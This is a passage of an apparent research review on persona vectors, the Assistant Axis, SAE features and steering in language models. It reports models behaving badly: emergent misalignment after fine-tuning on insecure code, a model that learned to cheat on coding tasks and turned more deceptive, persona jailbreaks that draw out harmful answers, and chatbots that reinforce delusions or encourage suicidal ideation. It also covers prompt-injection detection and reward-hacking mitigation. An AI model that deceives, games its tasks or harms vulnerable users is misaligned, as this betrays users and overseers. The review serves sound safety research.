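In the middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component. Lu and colleagues recommend using the difference of means in other models, because another model's first component might represent something else.

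A persona vector for hostility compares a trait with its opposite, whereas one side of the Assistant Axis is an average over a list of characters. The researchers drew up this list with Claude Sonnet 4, and a list with more accountants and fewer ghosts would give a somewhat different axis. A low projection also doesn't show which character the model has moved towards, since angel and demon, for instance, are about equally far from the Assistant.

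Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits, this time using opposed prompts. They kept a trait only if at least ten pairs differed in score by 50 points or more. Even fewer components accounted for 70% of the variance in trait space: four in Gemma and Qwen, and seven in Llama. The main component ran from traits such as calm, methodical and conscientious to ones such as flippant, mercurial and bitter.

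Because a few components account for most of the differences, many of the 240 vectors must overlap. A higher projection onto a vector for bitterness might therefore mean that the model has become more bitter, or only that it has become less like the Assistant in general. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) measured this kind of overlap by extracting vectors for 385 traits from the response means of Qwen 2.5-7B and calculating the correlation between every pair. A researcher could use correlations like these to check which other traits a vector is likely to measure.

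### Where the directions come from

Training the Assistant does not seem to have created these directions, because similar ones exist in the base model, which has only been through pretraining. Lu and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 27B by running the chat model's responses through the base model and repeating the analysis. The base and chat vectors for each role had a cosine similarity above 0.99, and the first three principal components had similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83.

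The figures for the components are probably more informative, because a role vector is an average activation and much of it is likely the same for every role, which raises the similarity. Both models also processed the same text, so the result shows that the base model already distinguishes these characters when it reads them, but not that it would write them in the same way.

Steering the base model tests whether the directions also affect what it writes. Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the corresponding base models while they completed phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant made the models describe supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, more often, and people with a religious or spiritual purpose less often. When the phrase was "I would describe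 myself as", the models listed agreeable traits, such as friendly and kind, more often. Lu and colleagues infer that the axis mostly comes from helpful human characters in the pretraining text, and that later training adds associations such as being an AI.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared 17 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B and found usable vectors very early in pretraining. They kept the standard procedure but replaced the system prompt with a description of a character called Alex, and each question with a situation for the model to continue, such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet.

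To check whether the labels mattered, the researchers also steered the model with random directions and with vectors computed from the same responses after randomly swapping the trait labels. Both had effects close to zero, while the effects of the real vectors were three to ten times larger. The researchers got similar results with another open model, Apertus-8B, whose earliest available version was saved 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

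The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the vector for the same trait at the end of pretraining. That is well above chance, since two random directions in thousands of dimensions have a similarity close to zero. An early direction shares enough with the later one to steer the same trait, which is a more accurate description than Moskvoretskii and colleagues' conclusion that the same direction persists through training.

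They found a similar gap between vectors extracted from different kinds of text. For evil, they compared vectors from descriptions of Alex, short dialogues and stories. The three vectors had pairwise similarities below 0.5, so changing the format altered the direction far more than changing the judge did. All three still made the model's text more evil, by an average of 9.9 to 12.8 points out of 100, but they emphasised different forms of evil. For example, the vector from descriptions produced more characters who lashed out after a threat to their pride, while the one from dialogues produced more who used their ideals to justify harm.

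A persona vector for evil is therefore one of several directions that can make a model's text more evil. Which one a researcher finds depends partly on the kind of text in the examples. Pooling the three formats gives a direction that depends less on any one of them, but it steered no better in this experiment, where its average effect was 12.4 points.

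## Can features computed at single tokens capture character too?

A standard SAE computes its features from the activation at a single token, so SAEs can be used to test the assumption that no single token carries a persona. If some of those features correspond to kinds of character, the model must represent character in individual activations at least some of the time. Several groups have found such features, and steering with them can change a model's behaviour a great deal. It is less clear that one token is enough to measure a trait.

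### Persona features and emergent misalignment

The best evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it malicious more generally. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) looked for the cause in the model's activations.

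OpenAI researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They ran the same 44 prompts through the original GPT-4o and through versions fine-tuned on bad advice, then ranked the features by how much their average values rose after fine-tuning. They steered with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

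The researchers call the strongest of these the "toxic persona" feature. It is most active on the speech of morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks (prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training) that tell the model to adopt a persona. When they added the feature's direction to GPT-4o's activations, the model answered like a comically evil character. Subtracting the direction from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

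The feature also helped to detect misalignment. Its average value separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the kinds of advice and code used for fine-tuning. It rose substantially even when only 5% of the training data was bad and the models still scored zero for misalignment. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model also scored zero on the main misalignment test, but it was more deceptive than a comparison model on other tests.

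The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often without increasing its factual errors, whereas another of the ten features, for sarcasm and satire, did increase them. An SAE can therefore separate kinds of bad character that a single persona vector for evil might combine.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports similar results in four open models. Steering with a single feature raised misalignment rates in aligned models to as high as 62%, and steering could also return misaligned models to near their original rates. The researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the view that a model learns its characters during pretraining.

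These results show that a direction learned from one activation at a time can control something much like a trait. But the experiment did not test whether a model's character can be judged from a single activation. Wang and colleagues averaged each feature's value over all the tokens of an example, except the system prompt, before comparing models. They could still tell the models apart using one prompt instead of 44, but that prompt also contains many tokens. They also steered at every token.

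Wang and colleagues also observe that many of the ten features seem to encode properties shared across long stretches of a document, and that they are active on tokens with no obvious connection to those properties. Most likely, the SAE picks up information about earlier context that each activation already contains.

### Features of the Assistant

*Many Are My Names* comes closer to testing what can be read from single tokens. The researchers compared three kinds of speaker in the small chat model Gemma-3-4B-IT: the default Assistant, four assigned personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and characters in stories that the model wrote. They read SAE features at the five tokens between the user's message and the reply, and at the words "you" and "I". From about 69,000 features in three layers, they discarded those that were rarely active, didn't distinguish the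 speakers or depended on the exact wording of the prompt. This left 529, and they used steering to find out what these did.

Six of these features made the role-played personas behave more like the Assistant while they kept their own identities. One made them comfort the user, and another made them ask whether the user had any questions. On average, the six were active in 82% of the Assistant's samples and 57% of the role-played ones, but each was active in at most 2.2% of the stories. Readiness to help could reasonably count as a trait, and here it showed at a handful of token positions.

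However, the user's messages differed between these settings. In the Assistant and role-play samples, the user expressed one of 25 emotions, while in the story samples the user asked for a story. The comforting feature was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for every persona, but this may reflect the user's emotion as much as the speaker's tendency to comfort. The steering result is more convincing, because turning the feature up made the personas more comforting.

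The researchers also found two features of what they call Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model writes as a character instead of as an Assistant describing one. Turning both features down restored the Assistant's usual way of speaking. One is active at only 1–3% of tokens, mainly the last token before the reply, so an average over the response would leave out its main position. It appeared in 91–100% of the samples for each persona and 7.7% of the Assistant's. The other stays active through continuous stretches of a character's speech, covering 21–43% of tokens.

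This second feature sometimes became active without any role-play instruction, most often when the user expressed stress or anger. In multi-turn conversations, Gemma entered the mode immediately, while Llama-3.1-8B drifted into it gradually. So even a state that shows clearly at one token can take several turns to appear.

The main experiment can't show how long any of these features would last in a conversation, because each reply was only 50 tokens long and the personas came from a system prompt such as "You are X."

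### Pushing one neuron at a time

If a single SAE feature can change a model's character, perhaps a single neuron can too. A neuron is one of thousands of simple units in each layer, and it adds a fixed direction to the residual stream in proportion to how active it is. The *Neuron Persona Library* catalogues how Qwen3-8B answered "Who are you?" when researchers pushed each of its 442,368 neurons up, and again when they pushed it down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, it claimed to be a smallpox virus when researchers pushed up one neuron in layer 7.

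The intervention was larger than the phrase "one neuron" suggests. The added vector ranged from 0.5 to 1.25 times the length of a typical activation at that layer. The researchers started with the longest vector and shortened it only if the reply was incoherent. Adding a random vector of the same length might also disturb the model's account of itself, so random vectors would be a useful comparison.

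The researchers used only one question, and it measured the identity the model claimed, not its traits. A model that claims to be a virus may still be polite and honest. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the replies, and no person has checked its labels. When the researchers reran 580 clear cases, 536 gave the same result.

The *Neuron Persona Library* is therefore evidence that many different directions can displace a model's usual answer about what it is. Because the researchers set the neurons' values instead of observing them, the paper doesn't show whether any of these neurons tracks a trait in ordinary use.

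### Do ordinary SAE features last?

A standard SAE could miss a lasting trait even if the model represents it. The SAE rebuilds each activation from a limited number of features, often about 20, and features for the trait must compete with features for the current word or its grammar. Bhalla and colleagues give the example of a feature for "The" at the start of a sentence. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a feature that is meant to detect backtracking in a model's reasoning but responds to the word "wait". Such a feature would be active on "Please wait by the entrance" and could miss "The route is blocked; let's return and try another".

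Luo and colleagues measured how long the signals of standard SAE features last. They found the tokens at which a feature was active and then measured the projection onto its direction some number of tokens later. Their measure of persistence at a distance of τ tokens is:

R(τ) = (mean projection τ tokens after the feature is active − overall mean) / (mean projection when the feature is active − overall mean)

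A value of 1 means the whole rise in the projection remains τ tokens later, and 0 means the projection has returned to its usual level.

A signal might last for a few tokens only because they belong to the same sentence. To separate this effect from continuity across a whole document, the researchers built a shuffled control by joining sentences from different documents. Each sentence remained coherent, but the subject and author changed from one sentence to the next.

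In natural documents, persistence stayed clearly above zero at 512 tokens, the longest distance tested. In shuffled documents, it fell to about zero much sooner. Persistence fell with distance τ roughly as τ^−0.32 in natural text, compared with τ^−0.87 to τ^−0.92 in shuffled text. If these formulas held exactly, persistence at 100 tokens would be about 23% of its one-token value in natural text and less than 2% in shuffled text.

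Most of the long-range persistence therefore depends on something the sentences of a document share, but the control can't show whether that is the author's character or the topic.

Luo and colleagues also found that a feature's earlier values help slightly in rebuilding later activations. The largest improvement was in the small model Pythia-160M, where values from one token earlier removed 0.89% of the standard SAE's remaining error. Values from shuffled documents gave no improvement.

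### Training features to last

Bhalla and colleagues introduced temporal SAEs, which reserve 20% of their features for high-level information. An extra term in the training objective pushes these features toward similar values at adjacent tokens of one text and different values in different texts. The other features do not have this constraint and can represent details that change from token to token.

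To test the method, the researchers trained probes on tokens from exam questions. Probes using the Temporal SAE's features identified a question's subject, and which question a token came from, more accurately than probes using features from two standard SAEs. They identified parts of speech about as accurately as the other probes. None of these labels describes a speaker's character. The researchers also present a case study of safety-related concepts, which is closer to character, although a text can discuss something dangerous without its author being malicious.

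A feature that is similar on adjacent tokens doesn't necessarily last much longer. When Luo and colleagues applied their measure of persistence to a Temporal SAE, the reserved features did not clearly differ from the others.

Lubana and colleagues instead used attention to predict each activation from the earlier ones, and described only the unpredicted remainder with a small set of features. If this works as intended, a trait that the speaker has already shown should fall mostly in the predicted part, and a sudden change of character should appear in the remainder. Luo and colleagues found that this method explained 62% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations, compared with 73% for a competing method of their own. They also compared how easily a language model could explain the features and how well the two methods separated subjects, but not how well either one tracked character.

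The chunk-level SAEs of Wang, Yang and colleagues are the most similar to persona vectors, because they average activations before extracting any features. The researchers divided documents into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and trained three designs on Qwen3.5-9B-Base:

- Mean-Chunk rebuilds the average activation of the chunk it receives.
- Cross-Chunk predicts the average activation of the neighbouring chunk. The language model processes the two chunks separately, so the SAE can succeed only by using information that both are likely to share.
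- Joint-Chunk does both.

The researchers sampled 1,000 features from each SAE. They counted a feature as high-level if at least six of ten passages that strongly activated it shared a concept that surface patterns, such as a fixed phrase, couldn't explain. By this measure, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's features were high-level, compared with 17.2% of a standard SAE's. After the researchers removed the usual cue words from passages of reasoning, Mean-Chunk still detected 66% of the backtracking, while both token-level SAEs detected less than 5%.

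This is good evidence that averaging helps an SAE find properties that no single word reveals. Backtracking is also something the model does over a passage, so it resembles a trait more than a passage's subject does. But features counted as high-level if they had any stable meaning or function, so the 34.8% doesn't show how many features concern character.

Cross-Chunk had the most persistent features. The researchers measured persistence as how often a feature was active in both of two adjacent chunks, minus the rate for pairs of chunks from different documents. As with the shuffled sentences, a shared subject can produce a high score. Averaging over each turn of a conversation might suit character better than averaging over arbitrary chunks. Wang, Yang and colleagues mention that Der and colleagues have trained SAEs on such averages to find high-level features in dialogue.

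### Persistent SAEs

In the methods above, researchers choose how much text to average or which features should last. A Persistent SAE learns how long each feature should last. Luo and colleagues kept the usual encoder, which computes a feature's value a(t) from the activation at token t alone, but added a state h(t) that carries earlier values forward:

h(t) = λh(t − 1) + (1 − λ)a(t)

The state starts at zero, and the SAE rebuilds the language model's activation from the states of all its features. Each feature has its own λ, which training can set anywhere between 0 and 0.999. A larger λ is useful only if the feature's earlier values help to rebuild later activations.

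For example, suppose a feature that responds to contempt has the value 10 at the first token of two conversations. In the first, the speaker insults someone once, so the value is 0 at every later token. In the second, the contempt is constant and the value stays at 10. The table gives the state h(t) for a fast feature (λ = 0.1) and a slow one (λ = 0.99).

| Token | One insult, λ = 0.1 | One insult, λ = 0.99 | Constant contempt, λ = 0.1 | Constant contempt, λ = 0.99 |
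|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.099 | 9.9 | 0.199 |
| 11 | about 0 | 0.090 | about 10 | 1.05 |
| 101 | about 0 | 0.037 | about 10 | 6.4 |

The fast feature responds to the insult immediately, but two tokens later the insult has almost no effect on its state. The slow feature barely responds to one insult, but its state keeps rising while the contempt continues. In the long run, a state with λ = 0.99 reduces independent noise as much as a plain average over (1 + λ) / (1 − λ) = 199 tokens would. It could therefore serve much the same purpose as a response mean while also giving a reading at every token.

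The SAEs learned values of λ much lower than 0.99. In Pythia-160M the median was about 0.13, and 95% of features were below about 0.45. The slowest-decaying feature that Luo and colleagues list for Gemma-2-2B has λ = 0.918. Its state halves about every eight tokens if nothing renews it, and it averages out noise about as well as a mean over 23 tokens. Training on sequences of 512 tokens instead of 32 raised the median in Pythia-160M only from 0.122 to 0.151. The median was higher in larger models, reaching 0.338 in Pythia-12B, still a very short memory.

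One possible reason is that the language model's activations already contain so much of the earlier context that the SAE gains little by storing it separately. This would favour single-token features. Another is that the SAE is trained to reconstruct whole activations, and a trait may account for too little of an activation to affect λ much.

Slow features were also harder to explain. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe each feature from the passages where it was most active, then use the description to predict where else it would be active. On Gemma-2-2B, the slowest 1% of features scored 0.79 and the fastest half scored 0.89. This test used the values a(t) rather than the intended states h(t), so it may underestimate how interpretable the slow features are. Slow features were active more often than expected at punctuation and conjunctions, and fast ones at nouns, so a comma may be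 a better place to look for lasting information than its meaning suggests.

To find out what the slow features represent, Luo and colleagues joined passages from exam questions on different subjects and trained a probe to identify the subject at each token. They gave the probe only some of the SAE's features at a time. Choosing the slowest features first worked nearly as well as using the subject labels to choose the most informative ones. Choosing the fastest first worked much worse, and often worse than choosing features at random from a standard SAE.

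The states were important to this result. In one sequence of four sentences on different subjects, the researchers compared how similar tokens were within a subject and between subjects. The difference in average similarity was 0.57 for the states of the slow features, but only 0.03 for the same features' values at individual tokens. So even features that follow the subject may do so unreliably from one token to the next, and a short running average can make the signal much clearer.

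The researchers then tested whether slow features could retain information about a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. They ran Gemma-2-2B on records of an agent's work, trained a probe to detect an injection at the end of the untrusted text, and applied the same probe up to 350 tokens later. They used only failed attacks, so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting that the agent had obeyed the attacker. Fast features and standard SAEs gave the clearest signal at first, but their accuracy then fell towards chance, while the slow features retained more of the signal.

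Stored memory alone is unlikely to explain this, because with λ = 0.918, less than a trillionth of the original state would remain after 350 tokens. Luo and colleagues suggest that the language model's later activations still carry information about the injection and keep making the same slow features active. If so, the SAE only needs to average over a few recent tokens to read that information.

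It is an open question whether this also works for character, because Luo and colleagues tested Persistent SAEs on subject matter and on retaining a warning, not on traits. A feature for hostility should stay active when a hostile speaker changes the subject, whereas the features in the subject test did well because they responded to that change. One slow feature in Gemma-2-2B responds to expressions of self-acceptance and emotional support. It might track a supportive speaker, but it could equally track self-help writing.

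## Do persona vectors predict and change behaviour?

A persona vector is useful for monitoring only if its readings help predict what a model will do. In the largest test so far, the Assistant Axis predicted harmful answers one turn later with moderate accuracy. The evidence that vectors can change behaviour is stronger, but the size of the effect varies widely between traits. A steered model may also talk as if it had a trait without acting on it.

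### Predicting harmful answers

Lu and colleagues tested whether a model's position on the Assistant Axis predicts harm. In the first turn of a conversation, they gave the model one of their 275 roles and one of ten unrelated questions, which made 2,750 openings. They then continued each opening with 440 harmful requests, one at a time, such as a question about how to carry out a ransomware attack. A judge model labelled the answers, and the researchers compared the share of harmful ones with the projection of the first response's mean activation onto the axis.

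Openings further from the Assistant led to more harm, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. In a linear fit, this distance accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in harm between openings.

A character's distance from the Assistant doesn't fully predict how often it gives harmful answers. The angel and the demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. If the Assistant Axis were horizontal, with the Assistant at (5, 0), the angel at (−3, 4) and the demon at (−3, −4), both characters would project to −3. They would differ only in the vertical dimension, which the projection leaves out.

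A high projection is therefore more informative than a low one. Openings at the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, while a low projection could reflect a demon, angel or bard persona. Lu and colleagues interpret this to mean that leaving the Assistant persona makes harmful traits possible but not inevitable.

The role prompt was still in the context when the model answered the harmful request, so it could have caused both the low projection and the harm. The correlation doesn't show that the projection predicts harm better than the word "demon" in the prompt does. It also doesn't show that the mean activation over the response predicts harm better than the activation at a single token in that response.

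*Persona Vectors in Games* used projections to describe behaviour, not to forecast it. Qwen 2.5-7B made decisions in six economic games after altruistic prompts, selfish prompts or none. Altruistic prompts raised the projection onto the altruism vector and the altruism ratings given by GPT-4.1-mini. Under these prompts, games with higher ratings also had higher projections. However, the projections and ratings came from the same responses, and GPT-4.1-mini had also selected the examples for the vector.

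### Steering along the Assistant Axis

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues added a vector along it at every token in a middle layer. They first used 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which models normally play while still identifying as an AI. When they steered the models away from the Assistant and asked questions such as "Where did you come from?", the models were more likely to take on the role completely. For example, Qwen 3 32B, playing an economist, claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

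Qwen tended to invent a human life for itself, Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities, and Llama did both about equally. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma switched to a theatrical, mystical style.

The researchers also tested steering on 1,100 prompts, each pairing a harmful question with a jailbreak that assigned the model a persona likely to answer it. Without steering, 65.3% to 88.5% of answers were harmful, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the questions came without a jailbreak. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced the share of harmful answers. The steered models usually still answered, but with harmless suggestions. For example, when Llama played an eco-extremist without steering, it suggested vandalism and cyberattacks, but when steered it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators.

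Steering away from the Assistant increased the share of harmful responses only slightly, perhaps because the jailbreaks had already raised it so much that there was little room for a further increase.

### Activation capping

Adding the same vector at every token also changes activations that were already normal. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which changes an activation only if its projection falls below a threshold τ:

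h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), the threshold τ is 2, and h = (3, −1). The projection is 1.0, which is 1 below the threshold, so the formula adds 1 × v to h. This gives (3.6, −0.2), whose projection is 2. An activation of (4, 2) has a projection of 4.0, which is above the threshold, so the formula leaves it unchanged.

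Despite its name, this version of capping sets a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which adapts the method to stop models from gaming their tasks, calls an operation like this a floor and uses "cap" only for a maximum. In its experiments, thresholds that produced a stronger effect also disturbed the model's activations more.

Lu and colleagues chose the threshold from the projections of 912,000 responses, which included both role play and the default Assistant. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th best balanced reducing harm with preserving ability. It was also close to the default Assistant's average, which is surprising for a persona near one end of the axis, unless the percentiles count down from the Assistant end. With the threshold near the Assistant's average, perhaps half of its ordinary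 responses would fall below it, so capping probably changes a good deal of normal text too.

Capping had to cover more than one layer, and the best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. These settings cut harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Even a 60% cut from the unsteered rates would leave 26% to 35% of answers harmful, far more than without a jailbreak. The researchers chose the settings using results from these same tests, so the reported reduction may be slightly optimistic.

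Four benchmarks tested whether holding a model close to its default persona has side effects: 541 problems on following instructions (IFEval), 1,400 on general knowledge (MMLU Pro), 1,000 in mathematics (GSM8k) and 171 on emotional intelligence (EQ-Bench). Performance did not suffer overall, and some settings slightly improved it. None of the benchmarks measures acting or fiction writing, the abilities this method seems most likely to damage.

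### Replayed conversations

Lu and colleagues then replayed several conversations that had gone wrong, sending the same user messages to a capped model:

- A jailbreak told Qwen to play a broker of insider information. Without capping, it gave unethical advice. With capping, it still took the role but refused or suggested legal alternatives.
- A user came to believe that they were discovering a new kind of mind in Qwen, and mentioned that their family was worried. The uncapped model called the user a pioneer. The capped model was more cautious and did not reinforce the delusion.
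- A user told Qwen about a traumatic experience and withdrew from other people. The uncapped model promised to be with them forever and missed a possible reference to suicide. The capped model remained supportive but encouraged contact with others.
- In the conversation where Llama had encouraged suicidal ideation, the capped model recognised signs of serious distress in the user.

In the last three conversations, the uncapped model's projection fell gradually, a pattern that Lu and colleagues also measured on a larger scale.

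Because the user messages were identical, the researchers could attribute the differences to capping. But real users would have responded to the capped model's answers. A user whose delusion the model doubted in the third turn might have calmed down, argued or left, and we can't tell which from the replay. The replay also covers only a handful of chosen conversations, some with simulated users, so it illustrates what capping can do but not how often it would help.

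### Does the model normally use the axis?

Steering shows that a direction can cause a behaviour, but not that the model uses that direction when it produces the behaviour without steering. Steering a rude model towards the Assistant end of the Assistant Axis might make it polite even if its rudeness had nothing to do with that axis.

Capping is a somewhat better test because it prevents the projection from falling during the conversation. If the fall causes the harm, preventing it should prevent the harm, as it did in the replays. However, capping also makes every activation below the threshold more Assistant-like, which could suppress harm that had another cause. A useful comparison would change the same activations by the same amounts along random directions or a direction for politeness.

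Several directions can also produce the same behaviour, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues found for the evil trait. Zeng and colleagues cite a proof by Venkatesh and Kurapath that steering vectors are non-identifiable, which broadly means that the available evidence doesn't single out one vector as correct.

In *Many Are My Names*, researchers computed a direction from the difference between Gemma's activations as the Assistant and in role play. They then steered Gemma with individual single-token SAE features and measured how far its activations moved along that direction. Some of the features that changed how Gemma wrote also moved its activations along the direction. The paper uses the direction only as a measure and doesn't treat it as the definitive Assistant direction.

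An SAE feature computed from one activation can shift a model along much the same scale as a vector averaged over whole responses. Successful steering with such a vector therefore isn't evidence that long text gives a better direction. Even activation capping, which Lu and colleagues used to stabilise entire conversations, compares the projection with the threshold separately at each token.

### Which traits does steering change?

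Zeng and colleagues mapped 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They scored each trait from 0 to 100 without steering and again at the highest strength they tried, and sorted the traits into three groups:

- Natural traits scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points from it.
- Steerable traits started below 70 and gained at least 10 points.
- Intractable traits started below 70 and gained no more than 10, or the usual procedure produced no usable examples of them.

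In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 natural and one intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable, 29 natural and five intractable, not counting evil, which the researchers treated separately. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were natural in both models. The largest gains were in traits that models don't usually show, such as hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy.

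The model's default traits already score near the top of the scale, so adding a trait's vector can't raise its score much, even if the vector is right. Subtracting the vector is a better test, and *PERSONA* did this for the Big Five. Adding the vector for "dependable" barely changed the trait's score, from 93.5 to 93.7, but subtracting it lowered the score to 68.9. Subtracting the vector for "calm" lowered that trait's score from 96.1 to 54.8. The vectors therefore do affect the model's default traits.

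A model can also appear resistant to steering because the extraction procedure fails. gpt-oss-20b refused to write any evil examples, so Zeng and colleagues could not compute a vector from it. When they added a vector from a fine-tuned version to the original model, evil behaviour appeared, along with some refusals in the model's written reasoning. The original model evidently had a usable direction for evil that the standard prompts could not reveal.

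Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They built each vector from 200 examples and added it at layer 15. GPT-4.1 then rated how strongly the responses showed the behaviour:

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
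| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen dispositions the model already has but is poor at supplying knowledge. This seems reasonable, since imitating Marie Curie requires facts about her life, whereas a more anxious answer can use the same facts as a calm one. Steering worked best on character traits, which also supports the idea of a trait vector.

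However, steered responses scored only 44.0 for relevance to the question, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two models that Bas and Novak prompted, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. Some steered responses therefore showed the trait without really answering the question. As steering became stronger, trait scores typically rose, peaked and then fell, while relevance and coherence fell throughout. A good vector could therefore look useless if it were tested at only one strength and that strength was too low or too high.

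Bas and Novak also tested whether the difference between the positive and negative examples predicted how well a vector would steer behaviour. Across the 50 behaviours, the correlation was −0.045, or practically zero. They describe the difference as one of activations in one place and of trait scores in another, so it isn't clear which they used.

Building vectors from more examples did help. In an illustration using a vegan persona, vectors from larger datasets worked at higher strengths before the text deteriorated, as would be expected if averaging over examples removes noise. This improvement didn't require longer responses.

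### Words and choices

Judge models usually rate what a steered model writes, but a model can sound generous without acting generously. *Persona Vectors in Games* could check for this because its games end in a measurable choice. In the dictator game, one player receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who cannot refuse or bargain. Qwen gave an average of $15 without steering and $55 when the researchers added three times the altruism vector.

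The model's explanations also changed. The word "kind" appeared about 1.1 times per response with this steering and 0.02 times without it. Subtracting three times the vector raised the frequency of "utility" from 0.2 to 1.5 times per response. Subtraction had weaker and less consistent effects on the choices themselves.

In another game, the model decided how much to pay a player to whom it had caused a loss. Strong altruism steering tripled the altruism ratings but raised the payment by only half. In a trust game, the model decided how much money to send to a player who had betrayed it. As steering with a forgiveness vector increased, the model wrote more about rebuilding confidence, and the judge gave it higher forgiveness ratings. But its choices became less forgiving, and it sent cautious amounts of around $30.

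The forgiveness vector may represent forgiving language better than forgiving decisions. The judge selects the examples for extraction by reading them, and text that talks about second chances is likely to score well. Alternatively, the model may treat a small, careful payment as the sensible way to forgive someone. In either case, a rating of the text was a poor guide to what the model did.

The researchers also built separate vectors for how altruistic or forgiving the model predicts other players will be. These vectors changed its predictions about other players more than the original ones did. A model may therefore have partly separate representations of its own altruism and other players' altruism, and a vector built from text about altruism in general could mix the two.

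These experiments used one 7-billion-parameter model. The altruism games involved a single decision, so they can't show whether a steered model would remain generous towards a player who kept exploiting it.

### Combining vectors

A character has many traits, so researchers have also tried steering with several vectors at once. In *PERSONA*, adding the vectors for "outgoing" and "compassionate" raised the model's scores for both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness.

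Zeng and colleagues found limits to this arithmetic by steering Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. They called a pair destructive if both traits scored more than 20 points lower than when steered alone. Some pairs of steerable traits were destructive, possibly because adding both vectors at full strength pushed the activations too far from their normal range. No pair that included a natural trait was destructive, probably because the model would show that trait without steering.

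*PERSONA* also tested combinations in 100 dialogues with eight scenarios each. A judge preferred the steered responses to the original model's in 73% to 91% of comparisons, depending on the model. However, before each response, the steered model analysed the situation and chose how strongly to express each trait. This extra step, rather than the vectors, may explain part of its advantage. Because the strengths could change with every response, the test doesn't show how long a fixed trait would last.

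Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, kept the steering constant over 20 turns. They wanted to study chatbots that worsen a user's mental health crisis, but without waiting months for such conversations to develop. They extracted vectors for eight harmful ways of responding, such as reinforcing paranoia or romanticising loss, in three open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

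Adding so many vectors at once can make a model incoherent. The researchers therefore ran each model on 500 varied prompts and found the main directions along which its activations differed. They kept only the part of each vector that lay within these directions, and added it at the layer where it worked best. For each model, they made one version that favoured coherence and another that favoured strong traits.

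On about 2,000 single messages, Qwen3-14B's average score for handling a crisis fell from 4.5 out of 5 to 3.5 in the coherent version and 2.8 in the strong one. In the 20-turn conversations, it fell from 4.6 to 2.4 and 1.8. Coherence also fell in these conversations, from 98 out of 100 to 78 and 63, so some of the bad advice may have come from general confusion. Judge models gave these scores, which Chia and colleagues acknowledge still need human evaluation.

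The steering did not simply disable the models' safety training. On 520 openly harmful requests, the steered versions of Llama 3.1 8B complied less often than the original, and Qwen3-14B's compliance rate rose only from 0.4% to at most 1.4%. A model can therefore refuse to help with a crime and still encourage a vulnerable user to withdraw from other people.

Chia and colleagues conclude that the harm accumulates over a conversation, because the steered models' scores dropped significantly after the second turn. But the longer test used different material from the shorter one. It split a single original message into sentences and gave the model one per turn, so the signs of a crisis appeared gradually. The model's earlier harmful replies also stayed in the context and could influence later ones. Switching off the steering after ten turns would show how much of the harm those earlier replies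 could sustain without it.

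## What happens to trait projections over a long conversation?

Lu and colleagues used the Assistant Axis to measure how a model's activations change without steering, which Chia and colleagues couldn't show because they held their steering constant. In Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, the projection onto this axis stayed near the Assistant's usual level when users wanted help with code or writing, and fell when users talked about their feelings or the nature of AI. The user's latest message predicted the next response's projection well, so it is less clear whether the models carried anything over from one turn to the next.

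### Drift in simulated conversations

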